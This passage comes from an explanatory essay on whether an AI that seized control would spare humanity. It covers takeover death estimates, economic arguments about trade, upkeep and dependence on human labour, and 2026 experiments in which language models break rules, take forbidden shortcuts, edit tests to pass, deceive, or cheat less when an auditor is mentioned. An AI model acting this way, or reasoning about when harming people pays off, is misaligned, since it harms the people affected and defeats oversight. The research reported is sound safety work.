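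One reader pointed out that an AI that had conquered the universe could run its own simulations, in which nobody rewards mercy, and would have more resources to do so if AIs usually win. Another doubted that anybody alive today can bind descendants who will no longer be in danger. Matolcsi himself worries that the AI might ignore rewards from people it has never seen, or might want things that no decent civilisation would give it. The scheme does show that an AI without any kindness could have a reason to spare Earth, but that reason is only as strong as the AI's belief that such benefactors exist, and it would do little for people who stood in the way during the takeover.

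### How likely takeover is to kill most people

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Greenblatt, who considers only takeovers by misaligned AIs, estimates that about half of all people would die on average and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. He lowered the extinction estimate from one in three after further thought.

His reasoning about industrial expansion follows the model closely. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from payment, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. People therefore survive the expansion in about 70% of cases (0.85 × 0.8 = 68%). After allowing for AIs that care a good deal or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.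 The rest of the risk comes mainly from violence during the takeover, with a small part from AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people.

These are personal judgments, and the result depends almost entirely on the 85%. A reader who shared much of Greenblatt's reasoning gave only a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little, mostly because aliens might one day trade for human survivors. Replacing the 85% with that figure, and leaving the other step unchanged, lowers the chance that people survive the expansion to 8 to 12%. Both agree that sparing humanity would take few of the AI's resources, but they disagree about the lower limit on W, which can't be calculated.

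Sparing Earth would take few of an AI's resources, which is a good reason not to treat extinction as certain after a takeover. It doesn't give much reason to expect safety, because even on Greenblatt's figures billions of people would probably die.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Another argument that an AI would leave us alone comes from ecology. Humans do not wipe out many species that they could. They keep bees to pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish because exterminating them would be a lot of trouble, and mostly ignore plankton. Proponents argue that an AI with different goals from ours would likewise probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. They say greater ability would not change this, because it makes rivals easier to avoid as well as easier to eliminate.

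Bees are safe only while they are useful, and whether humans would stay useful to an AI is a separate question. The jellyfish example is better, but it depends on how far ahead the stronger side plans, because avoidance has to continue indefinitely and elimination happens only once. If avoiding a nuisance takes 1 unit of resources a year and eliminating it takes 50, elimination uses less in total for anyone who plans more than 50 years ahead. Reducing both amounts to a tenth doesn't change that threshold. A diver on holiday will always swim away from jellyfish, but an AI with plans for the next million years might choose to eliminate a nuisance.

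The plankton example supports the opposite conclusion. People burn coal and oil for reasons unrelated to plankton, and the carbon dioxide has made the surface of the sea roughly 30% more acidic. Those who use the ecological argument admit that indifference can be very destructive, citing rainforest plants and animals. They also accept that human welfare under an indifferent AI would depend entirely on its goals. This is a large concession, because side-effect harm is Soares and Christiano's main worry. Comparing avoidance with elimination doesn't address that harm, because an indifferent AI would be choosing between taking care to prevent it and carrying on as before.

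Counting peaceful relationships between species is also a biased test, because it leaves out the species that people have already driven to extinction. Most of the survivors live where humans have had little use for the space. Where humans did want the space, other species fared worse. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans and their livestock made up about 96% of all mammals by weight. Greater ability made this possible by letting people use more land, and an AI that expanded its industry across Earth would leave much less room than humans have left.

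### Whether suffering is inefficient

A related argument is that suffering will disappear because advanced agents will have no use for it. West (2017) uses it to argue that the future will probably be good. In his view, people are mostly lazy and seldom cruel, so they cause suffering only when that is the easiest way to get what they want. The most efficient methods do not seem to need it. Lorries replaced horses and mules, meat grown from cells could replace farm animals, and robots could do the work of slaves. As technology improves, the easiest method should increasingly be one that avoids suffering.

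Factory farming had originally led West to the opposite view. About 320 million Americans were killing around ten billion farmed land animals a year, or more than 30 per person, and technology had made the animals' lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outdoors because the birds developed a vitamin D deficiency without sunlight. Synthetic vitamins later let farmers keep chickens indoors all their lives, and antibiotics let them pack the birds together until each had about 67 square inches, roughly two-thirds of a sheet of paper. Nobody wanted the birds to suffer, but farmers no longer had to give them as much sunlight and space to keep them healthy.

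Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, argues that West's examples have been misread. Engines replaced horses because horses were slower and weaker, and would have replaced them even if horses had felt nothing. Suffering accompanied the inefficient method but did not make it inefficient, and nothing guarantees that suffering and inefficiency will go together in future.

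Slavery is an even weaker example than Buhler allows. American slaveholders were still making money in 1860, and it took a war to stop them, even though West suggests that industry had made slavery unnecessary for creating wealth in much of the United States.

West replied to Buhler that quicksort, a standard fast way to sort a list, presumably involves no suffering, and that a version that did suffer would probably be slower. He said he would be surprised if anyone were more than 90% sure that the same isn't true of more complicated programs. Buhler agreed that this was their main disagreement. He accepted that suffering may be an inefficient way to motivate a program, but said it could be useful for other reasons, and cited work by the researcher Tobias Baumann on experiments that need a subject capable of feeling. A commenter on West's original post had suggested other uses, such as games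 with conscious characters and the punishment of digital minds.

Another reader, Vasco Grilo, suggested that suffering does limit factory farming, since beyond a certain point injured and dying animals cost the farmer money. Buhler answered that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs. A bird with the same body but no feelings would need the same treatment. The history of vitamins supports his answer, because farmers met the birds' physical need for them without improving the birds' experience.

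Baumann (2017), in *S-risks*, warns that new technology combined with indifference could produce suffering on a vast scale, much as it did in factory farming. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, summarises the definition of s-risks, or suffering risks, in Baumann's later book *Avoiding the Worst* as risks of suffering on an astronomical and unprecedented scale. Baumann's concern holds even if suffering is not efficient in general, as long as some very common activity causes it and the people or AIs in charge do not care enough to change their methods. West objected that a few plausible examples would not make the future bad on balance, because most computation would have to involve suffering for that to happen. Buhler had not claimed that most computation would. He argued only that efficiency gives no reason to expect less suffering, and he has the better case on that point. West came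 to worry more that suffering might be useful, and wondered whether the most efficient paperclip-making AI might be one that was miserable about the lack of paperclips.

Buhler tentatively accepts West's second argument, that even where the cruel method remains cheapest, technology may reduce the extra cost of a kinder one. Some people already pay more for eggs from better-treated hens or for chocolate made without slave labour, and hardly anyone pays extra for cruelty. This is the condition w > f again, with f falling over time.

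Progress on f has been slow for cultivated meat, the case West relied on most. *Cultivating doubt*, a sceptical essay on the subject, treats cost as a continuing obstacle and mentions a product on sale in Singapore that contained only 3% cultivated cells. Most people care somewhat about animals but still buy factory-farmed products.

Factory farming is weak evidence against Christiano's claim that slight concern would be enough, because treating animals better would take a much larger share of people's resources than sparing humanity might take of an AI's. Suppose a household with an income of $80,000 spends $1,000 a year on meat, eggs and milk, and kinder versions would cost 50% more. The extra $500 is about 0.6% of its income. Sparing humanity might take a billionth of an AI's resources, a share about six million times smaller. Factory farming is better evidence about an AI in a race or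 at risk of losing control, which might have to give up 1% or more of its resources to spare people.

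## Whether humans would be worth more to an AI alive

An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to spare people even if it didn't care about them, because killing them would deprive it of what they produce. People often confuse the claim that an AI couldn't manage without humans with the claim that it would gain by trading with them. Gains from trade could last forever without protecting anyone, while dependence would protect people for only as long as it lasted.

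### What the weaker side can sell

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
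| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is greater in buns. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania gives up fewer buns per hotdog, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. Both countries gain from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog. At a price of two, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five, compared with each country making everything itself.

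Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage implies that an AI would gain by trading with humans, however much more productive it was. But the theorem compares trade only with the two sides leaving each other alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's countries can each choose to be self-sufficient because they own themselves and what they have. A dictator of England who had conquered Portugal would still give the Portuguese the work they did relatively best, but whether they benefited would depend on the dictator.

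### The cost of upkeep

Suppose a person supplies an AI with 10 units of value a year, and lives on land and energy from which the AI could make 50. The AI gets nothing from that person by ignoring them, 10 by trading, and 50 by taking the land and energy for itself. It prefers trade only if

T > R − k

where T is the yearly value of the trade, R is what the AI could make from the person's resources, and k is the yearly cost of taking and holding them. With these figures k has to be above 40. If it is, the person survives because theft is expensive, and the trade itself has done little to protect them.

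The person could also survive on less land and energy. If they used a sixth as much, R would be about 8, and the AI would gain by keeping them alive. This gives the AI a reason to keep people alive in much poorer conditions, but not to leave them what they have now.

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size produces roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool about ten of the most powerful AI chips. An AI that could make as many chips as it liked would have to choose between using that land to feed one person and using it to power ten more chips. That choice does not arise in 2026, because chip factories limit the supply of chips much more than farmland does.

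### Working horses

Horses are the usual historical test case. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell 87%, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026, citing census figures).

There was always some work that horses were relatively good at. In 1956 farmers still used them for about 12% of the acreage they sowed with corn and cotton planters, often on farms too small to justify a tractor. But two-thirds of the farms that worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days that year, and the animals had to eat every day. Around 1920, roughly a quarter of American cropland was used to grow their feed. A farmer who bought a tractor could plant his feed land with crops to sell. Csorba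 cites a study in which tractors also cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

The number of horses and mules on farms fell slowly at first, by 44% in the 20 years to 1940, then by 46% in the next ten years and 57% in the eight after that. Between 1948 and 1958, inspected plants slaughtered horses and mules for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, in numbers equal to about 40% of the decline on farms.

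*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives reasons to expect humans to fare better than horses did. Engines could replace nearly everything a working horse did, but people can learn new jobs and use new machines. People also own the AIs, and will spend some of the profits on one another's work. Versatility helps people less as AIs become able to do the new jobs and run the machines themselves. Ownership is a real difference, since horses owned nothing, but an AI takeover would end it.

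Several million horses live in the United States today, mainly because people like to ride them. They survived because their owners felt affection for them, and an indifferent AI would feel none for humans.

### Limited computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best case that human work will keep its value, in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that computing power will always be finite, so using it for one job leaves less for others. In his example, an AI with a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by doing a doctor's work or $2,000 by doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient instead, it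 produces $1,000, and the human would have to produce $1,200 elsewhere to make up the difference.

Smith argues that cheaper computing does not change this, because a richer economy keeps finding more valuable uses for it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar result with a formal model. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, the wage of a worker who competes with it settles at

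W = A × c

where c is the computing power needed to replace the worker and A is what the economy produces with one more unit of it. People whose work is not worth automating earn less than their own A × c. Wages stay above zero, and on average they exceed those before such AI existed. But computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards nothing.

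The formula also implies that an AI would benefit from keeping a person alive if the computers that would replace them need more land and energy than they do. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. The land that feeds one person could power about ten of the best chips of 2026, which together perform about 2 × 10^16. By this crude measure, that land could support the computing of between a fiftieth of a brain and two brains. People may therefore still be an efficient use of land, but a fiftyfold improvement in chips would make them inefficient even on the highest estimate. This could happen sooner, because AIs already do many jobs with far less computing than a brain uses.

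Smith acknowledges that starving people to run more AI could make economic sense if more energy were all it took to make more computing power. He thinks this unlikely, partly because chip factories are so hard to build that their cost doubles about every four years, and partly because governments would limit how much energy AI could take. He also assumes that people own the AIs. His argument about jobs is reasonable for a world where governments remain in charge, but it does not bound what an AI would do after taking control from them.

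Others expect people to prosper without depending on wages. Barnett, who argued that an AI would usually prefer compromise to war, also argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that advanced AI could push wages below what a person needs to live. In *Life after work* (2025), he and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, predict that most people will nevertheless be much better off, because they will have income from investments and other sources. On that view, people's survival depends on their property, and therefore on whether powerful AIs continue to respect it. Proposals for AI legal rights are meant to ensure that they do.

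### An AI that lives on taxes

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an all-powerful AI with no concern for people would usually stop short of taking everything. If it seizes all that people have, it gets S once and only a small amount s in each later period, because people no longer have a reason to produce. If it taxes them, it gets T in every period. Taxing is better if

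δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value the AI places on a gain one period later. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.44. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it can live indefinitely, and compares it to a dictator who wants his subjects to be productive.

The model leaves out one option, which is to remove the people and use their land for something else. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage: the AI has harder problems to think about than mining zinc, so it leaves the zinc to humans. But that is a reason to want the zinc mined cheaply, and machines might do it for less than people cost to keep. Suppose clearing the people away costs D once and then brings in R every period. The AI does it if

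(R − T)/(1 − δ) > D

With the earlier figures of 50 for R and 10 for T, the left side is 400 if δ is 0.9 and 4,000 if δ is 0.99. A more patient AI rules people more mildly as long as they are the best use of their land, but it is also more willing to accept the losses involved in getting rid of them once they are not.

Thompson accepts that his reasoning applies equally to an AI that enslaves people. Such an AI would give them food, medical care and education to the extent that this raised their output. American slavery, which stayed profitable until war ended it, shows how cruelly owners can treat workers they have an interest in keeping alive.

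### Mutual value and the ability to make agreements

The economist Joshua Gans responds to the argument that an AI would kill everyone because it feared that they would destroy it. He says that people will not want to destroy something so valuable to them, and that they are already refusing to slow AI development for that reason. An AI would therefore have nothing to fear until it stopped being useful.

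This weakens one motive for attacking humans but not the others. An AI that wanted the land would still have a reason to take it. The value of AI in general also doesn't protect any particular system. Companies retire a model once they have a better one, and they would have more reason to do so if they found that it had unintended goals. A misaligned AI could therefore be right to expect that people would replace it, even if they had no wish to live without AI.

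Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks humans do not trade with ants because the two cannot communicate, not because ants have nothing to offer. This answers a common objection to the idea that AIs would trade with humans, which is that humans do not trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing off other insects. She estimates that a colony of a million would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, which is probably cheaper than a human cleaner. But people cannot tell ants what the job is, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Humans and AIs can talk to each other and make agreements.

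Grace adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it. She is right that trade can still be worthwhile for a much more powerful side. But a builder who could talk to ants would pay them to leave the building site and still build there. An AI would pay people no more to move than it would cost to remove them by force, and they would still need somewhere to go. Grace also concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that humans would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us.

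### Whether people are ever the best means

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values symmetry. Such an AI would get some value from humans, who are fairly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels. But it could get more by rearranging the same atoms into something more symmetrical, or into factories that made symmetrical objects faster. They say the same about an AI that values truth or beauty.

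Even if only humans could serve the AI's purpose, it would have little reason to keep the present population living as it does now. It could clone the most symmetrical person and house the copies using as few resources as possible. Farmers did much the same to hens, breeding them to lay faster and moving them into factory farms.

The strength of this reply depends on the state of technology. If an AI could build almost anything, it is hard to think of a job for which an unmodified human would be the best tool. To say that there will always be such a job is to claim that no other method would be more efficient, including methods nobody has thought of, and such claims have often been wrong. For the AIs of 2026 the reply is mostly false, because people are the most efficient way, and often the only way, to do much of what those AIs need.

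### What an AI would lose by killing everyone too soon

The research group AI Impacts considers Yudkowsky's scenario of everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second, and argues that the AI responsible would probably die too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI might be able to work all this out, but unless it had tested itself at every step, its survival would depend on skills it had never used.

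This is one of the better arguments that a harm would be uneconomical, because it requires very little knowledge of what the AI wants. Almost any long-term goal is harder to achieve if the AI stops working. Based on Ord's estimate of how quickly galaxies move out of reach, waiting ten years would lose an AI only about two parts in a billion of everything it could obtain. A 1% chance of failing to restart chip production would be an expected loss five million times larger.

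The bound holds only under certain conditions, however. An AI with only short-term goals might not care whether its chips wore out, though AI Impacts notes that such an AI would also have less reason to seek power. An AI might overrate its own skills, or decide that waiting was more dangerous than acting if it expected people to shut it down next month. One reader also complained that the essay passes over partial solutions. For example, an AI that could manage on 1% of the world's chips could keep the rest as spares and have much longer than seven years to learn how to make more.

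The argument also applies only to as many people as the AI needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about that number. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the AI would need far more, possibly tens of millions or more, because people do small essential jobs all over the world, such as tending a mine in Chile or running cable through a crawl space. Eighty million people is about 1% of humanity, so even on an estimate like Lee's, an AI could do without nearly everyone.

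### Taking control and keeping people at work

An AI that depends on human labour can still seize power. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on the people who grow their food, and this dependence has seldom prevented them from holding power.

AI Impacts replies that an AI would have to persuade or coerce every group of workers with the relevant skills, in many countries, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. But it would not need to convince them of anything unusual. Engineers keep a power station running because they are paid to, and most would carry on if their orders and wages still came from the same company. If they learned what was happening, they could strike, but that would give them some power over the AI only if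 enough of them acted together and the AI could not replace them.

The workers might not need much skill either. Lee accepts that, a decade or more before robots could do everything, an AI could run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as it told them, but he does not think people would tolerate it. On a podcast episode presented by Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a milder version, in which AIs coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone, as a step towards a robot economy.

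### How far the dependence still holds

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. No such population exists in December 2026. AIs now do much of the software and research work behind new AIs, so they still need people mostly for physical work: mining, building, repairs and running chip factories.

Robots can do some of this. Companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year when Cotra and Lee spoke, but the robots were not yet very useful. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their software, which could improve quickly. Lee gives more importance to their physical limits. A human hand has a dense array of touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry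 vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

If production began at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth, provided the robots lasted that long. Lee doubts that such a trend has begun. He mentions a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots have not spread everywhere.

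Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They differ partly because Cotra takes seriously the idea that very capable AIs could bypass robots by directing laboratory work until they had tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copied themselves. Lee agrees that this is possible but expects it to take decades.

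On either forecast, an AI that killed everyone at the end of 2026 would almost certainly destroy itself too. How many more years that will be true is much less certain, and it may stop being true without any warning from the AI. AI Impacts observes that people would more easily notice an AI learning to make chips or run a power grid than an AI lying about its goals. But chip makers and power companies have commercial reasons to teach AIs those skills, and Cotra expects them to race to do it as soon as they can. A misaligned AI would then not need to prepare in secret, because its owners would be paying for the preparations.

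## Whether present AI systems weigh costs

AIs' dependence on human work protects people only from an AI that works out what it would lose by killing them and acts on the result. Researchers can test whether present systems behave this way by separately varying what a system loses by a forbidden act, what it gains, how good the honest alternative is, and the chance of being caught. If misbehaviour rises and falls accordingly, the system acts as though it weighs losses against gains. A low rate of misbehaviour does not show this, because a system trained to follow rules would also seldom misbehave, whatever it stood to lose.

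### Changing the fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports the most direct test of the effect of price. Twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine and the likelihood of an audit, and ran each combination 25 times.

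Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so a buyer who cares only about money breaks it if

q × F < $2,400

where F is the fine and q is the chance of having to pay it. The smallest fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, so breaking the rule was cheaper. The largest was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, which made obeying cheaper as long as q was above one third. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the buyer obeys when the rule is worded as a command.

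| | No fine | $2,400, audit unlikely | $7,200, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who counts only money | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Buyer who always follows rules | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 100 |

Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule until the prompt mentioned a small fine, and then usually chose the cheaper supplier. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Other models hardly reacted, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed in every run with the small fine.

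Even Gemini did not calculate consistently. In another version, the prompt said that buyers could use any supplier but that uncertified ones might cost extra. With the largest fine, the certified supplier was then the better choice financially, yet Gemini chose it in only 18% of runs. News about enforcement also had effects that money alone cannot explain. When Grok 4.1 Fast learned that another company had been fined, its compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%. Even if the $2,400 fine had been certain, it would only have cancelled the saving, so Grok must have responded to something else, perhaps the company's reputation or the sense that the rule was serious.

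### Changing the alternative and the stakes

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team was running out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

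Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate at which models took the shortcut from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate. That result is compatible with cost weighing because the approved procedure still worked in those runs, so higher stakes made both routes more valuable and gave the models no extra reason to prefer the shortcut. Blocking the procedure, by contrast, made only the honest route worse. Raising the stakes with the procedure blocked would have been a better test, but the experiment did not include that combination.

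Usefulness also affected the models' choices, as they took a permitted shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it did not. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, a reminder to report obstacles rather than break policy cut shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4. Giving the models a better alternative, an official way to report the obstacle, was no more effective than the reminder.

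Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, found a similar pattern in about 39,000 runs with seven open-weight models. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, models used a forbidden tool more often when the approved one had failed permanently than when it was only delayed. Changes to the stakes had mixed effects. Mentioning an incentive slightly reduced false reporting, from 36.7% to 32.5%, while an internal rule implying that the model should report a false figure raised it from 1.2% to 24.8%.

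The largest experiment, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), gives less support to the idea that models weigh costs. It collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and varied twelve features of the situation. Six should matter to a strategic agent, such as whether humans would review the action. The other six included the date and instructions about acting independently. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Whether a forbidden act would achieve its purpose made little difference, although this should matter a great deal to an agent that weighs gains. The paper notes that its cues about this were subtle, so the models may have missed them.

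### Changing the chance of being caught

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. A model cheated if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one. In half the runs, the prompt said that a human auditor would review every change.

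| | Cheated, no auditor mentioned | Cheated, auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The auditor apparently influenced only two of the seven models. This finding is tentative because the comparisons of individual models were not planned in advance, and the planned test on the first five models was not statistically significant. Adding one sentence to the prompt was far more effective. No model cheated in any of 280 runs when the prompt gave the specification priority and allowed models to leave the faulty test unpassed. That sentence made honesty a better option, but it also settled which instruction to follow, so the result does not prove that the models had been weighing costs.

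*DecepEval* (2026) reports that inducements raised deception in all ten fields it covered. Deception was least common in software engineering, at 37.2%, compared with 74.3% in medicine and life sciences. The risk of exposure may explain the difference, since claims about software are easier to check by running the program, but the fields differ in many other ways.

Punishment deters only an agent that counts it as a loss. In a simulated society of AI agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an agent named Anchor received 54 of 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its instructions were to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated each report against it as more conflict. Outsiders who knew the penalty but not the instructions would have predicted that the sanctions would deter it.

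An agent can also respond to gains without deliberately weighing anything. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that models playing games often broke public promises when this gave them a higher payoff, but most did so without noting in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. A cost argument could still apply to them, provided they respond to losses as reliably as to gains.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

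To weigh a gain against a cost, an agent needs some way to compare them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. Such a function gives every outcome a number, and the agent prefers the outcome with the higher one. No utility function can fit an agent that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

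The researchers found that the answers were highly consistent, and more so in larger models. They also tested whether models value a gamble at the average of its possible results, so that a 50% chance of something worth 10 is worth 5. Anyone who multiplies the gain by the chance of success in a cost argument is assuming that the AI does this.

Critics object that Mazeika and colleagues forced models to choose even when the models had no preference. A model might then pick whichever option came first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and treated answers that changed with the order as indifference. Another objection is that quick answers may not reflect considered judgment. The researchers calculated "exchange rates", or how many lives of one group a model would trade for one life of another. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika's later comment that letting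 models reason first brought these rates much closer to one.

A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to its behavior. Ozer and Nti first asked the models about imaginary dilemmas, and GPT-5.6 rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200. It then cheated in 103 of 120 programming runs. Consistent answers are therefore evidence that a model can rank outcomes, but only weak evidence that the ranking controls its actions.

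### Failures that serve no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 3, its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. The mean squared error is 9 in both cases, but all of it is systematic in the first case and erratic in the second. The researchers called the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

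In tests of scientific knowledge, programming and safety, the share of models' error that came from inconsistency rose the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal.

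*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, points out that the paper's measure of incoherence ignores how often a model fails. A model that almost never errs counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while one that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the questions may cause the pattern. The researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, but longer reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers.

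In the discussion of RobertM's critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the main idea that random errors are less likely to add up to a sustained effort in one direction. This idea is reasonable for tasks with a well-chosen target, as in these experiments. But the researchers worry that systematic error would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards the wrong target.

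Their result is compatible with Mazeika's, because a model could rank outcomes consistently in short answers and still act erratically over a long task. Erratic behaviour would make a long, coordinated takeover harder, but it would also cause accidents that deterrence could not prevent, because the AI would not be choosing them for a gain.

### Which AI the argument is about

Models differ so much that a claim about what "an AI" would do means little unless it is about a specific model. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the rate of cheating ranged from 0% to 100%. Across all versions of the rule and the fine, the twelve models that Okamoto and colleagues tested obeyed in 43.5% to 89.5% of runs. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

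Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to state things it knows to be false. Models that cheat also differ in what they admit. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120.

An average cheating rate can hide where the danger comes from. Suppose 99% of runs use a model that cheats 1% of the time and the other 1% use a model that always cheats. About 2% of all runs then involve cheating, and the rarely used model accounts for about half of those. A bound on risk has to cover such exceptions, as it would for a large population of independent agents. It also has to cover the next release, because a new model can behave very differently from the one before it.

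A low rate of cheating also doesn't show what restrains a model. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's experiment never cheated, with or without an auditor. They may have followed the rules regardless of the cost, which would be reassuring about those models but would not support a cost argument.

### Whether more capable systems will weigh costs better

There are good reasons to expect present AI systems to weigh costs. Mazeika and colleagues found more consistent preferences in larger models, and companies are training AIs to carry out long tasks, which requires comparing plans and correcting mistakes. The evidence from behaviour is weaker so far. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend, as models improved, in how much strategic features mattered, though the newest model they tested was GPT-5.2.

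Better judgment would strengthen one premise of the argument that an AI would find harm uneconomical, but it could make harm either rarer or more common. Suppose an AI has 100 opportunities to do harm and misjudges one in ten, in either direction. If harm would be worthwhile for the AI in only 5 of them, it attempts 14 on average, and nearly 10 of those are mistakes. An AI with perfect judgment would attempt only 5. But if harm would be worthwhile in 90 of them, the error-prone AI attempts 82 on average, while the AI with perfect judgment attempts all 90. Which case applies depends on the AI's goals and its alternatives.

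The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Models that suspect a test

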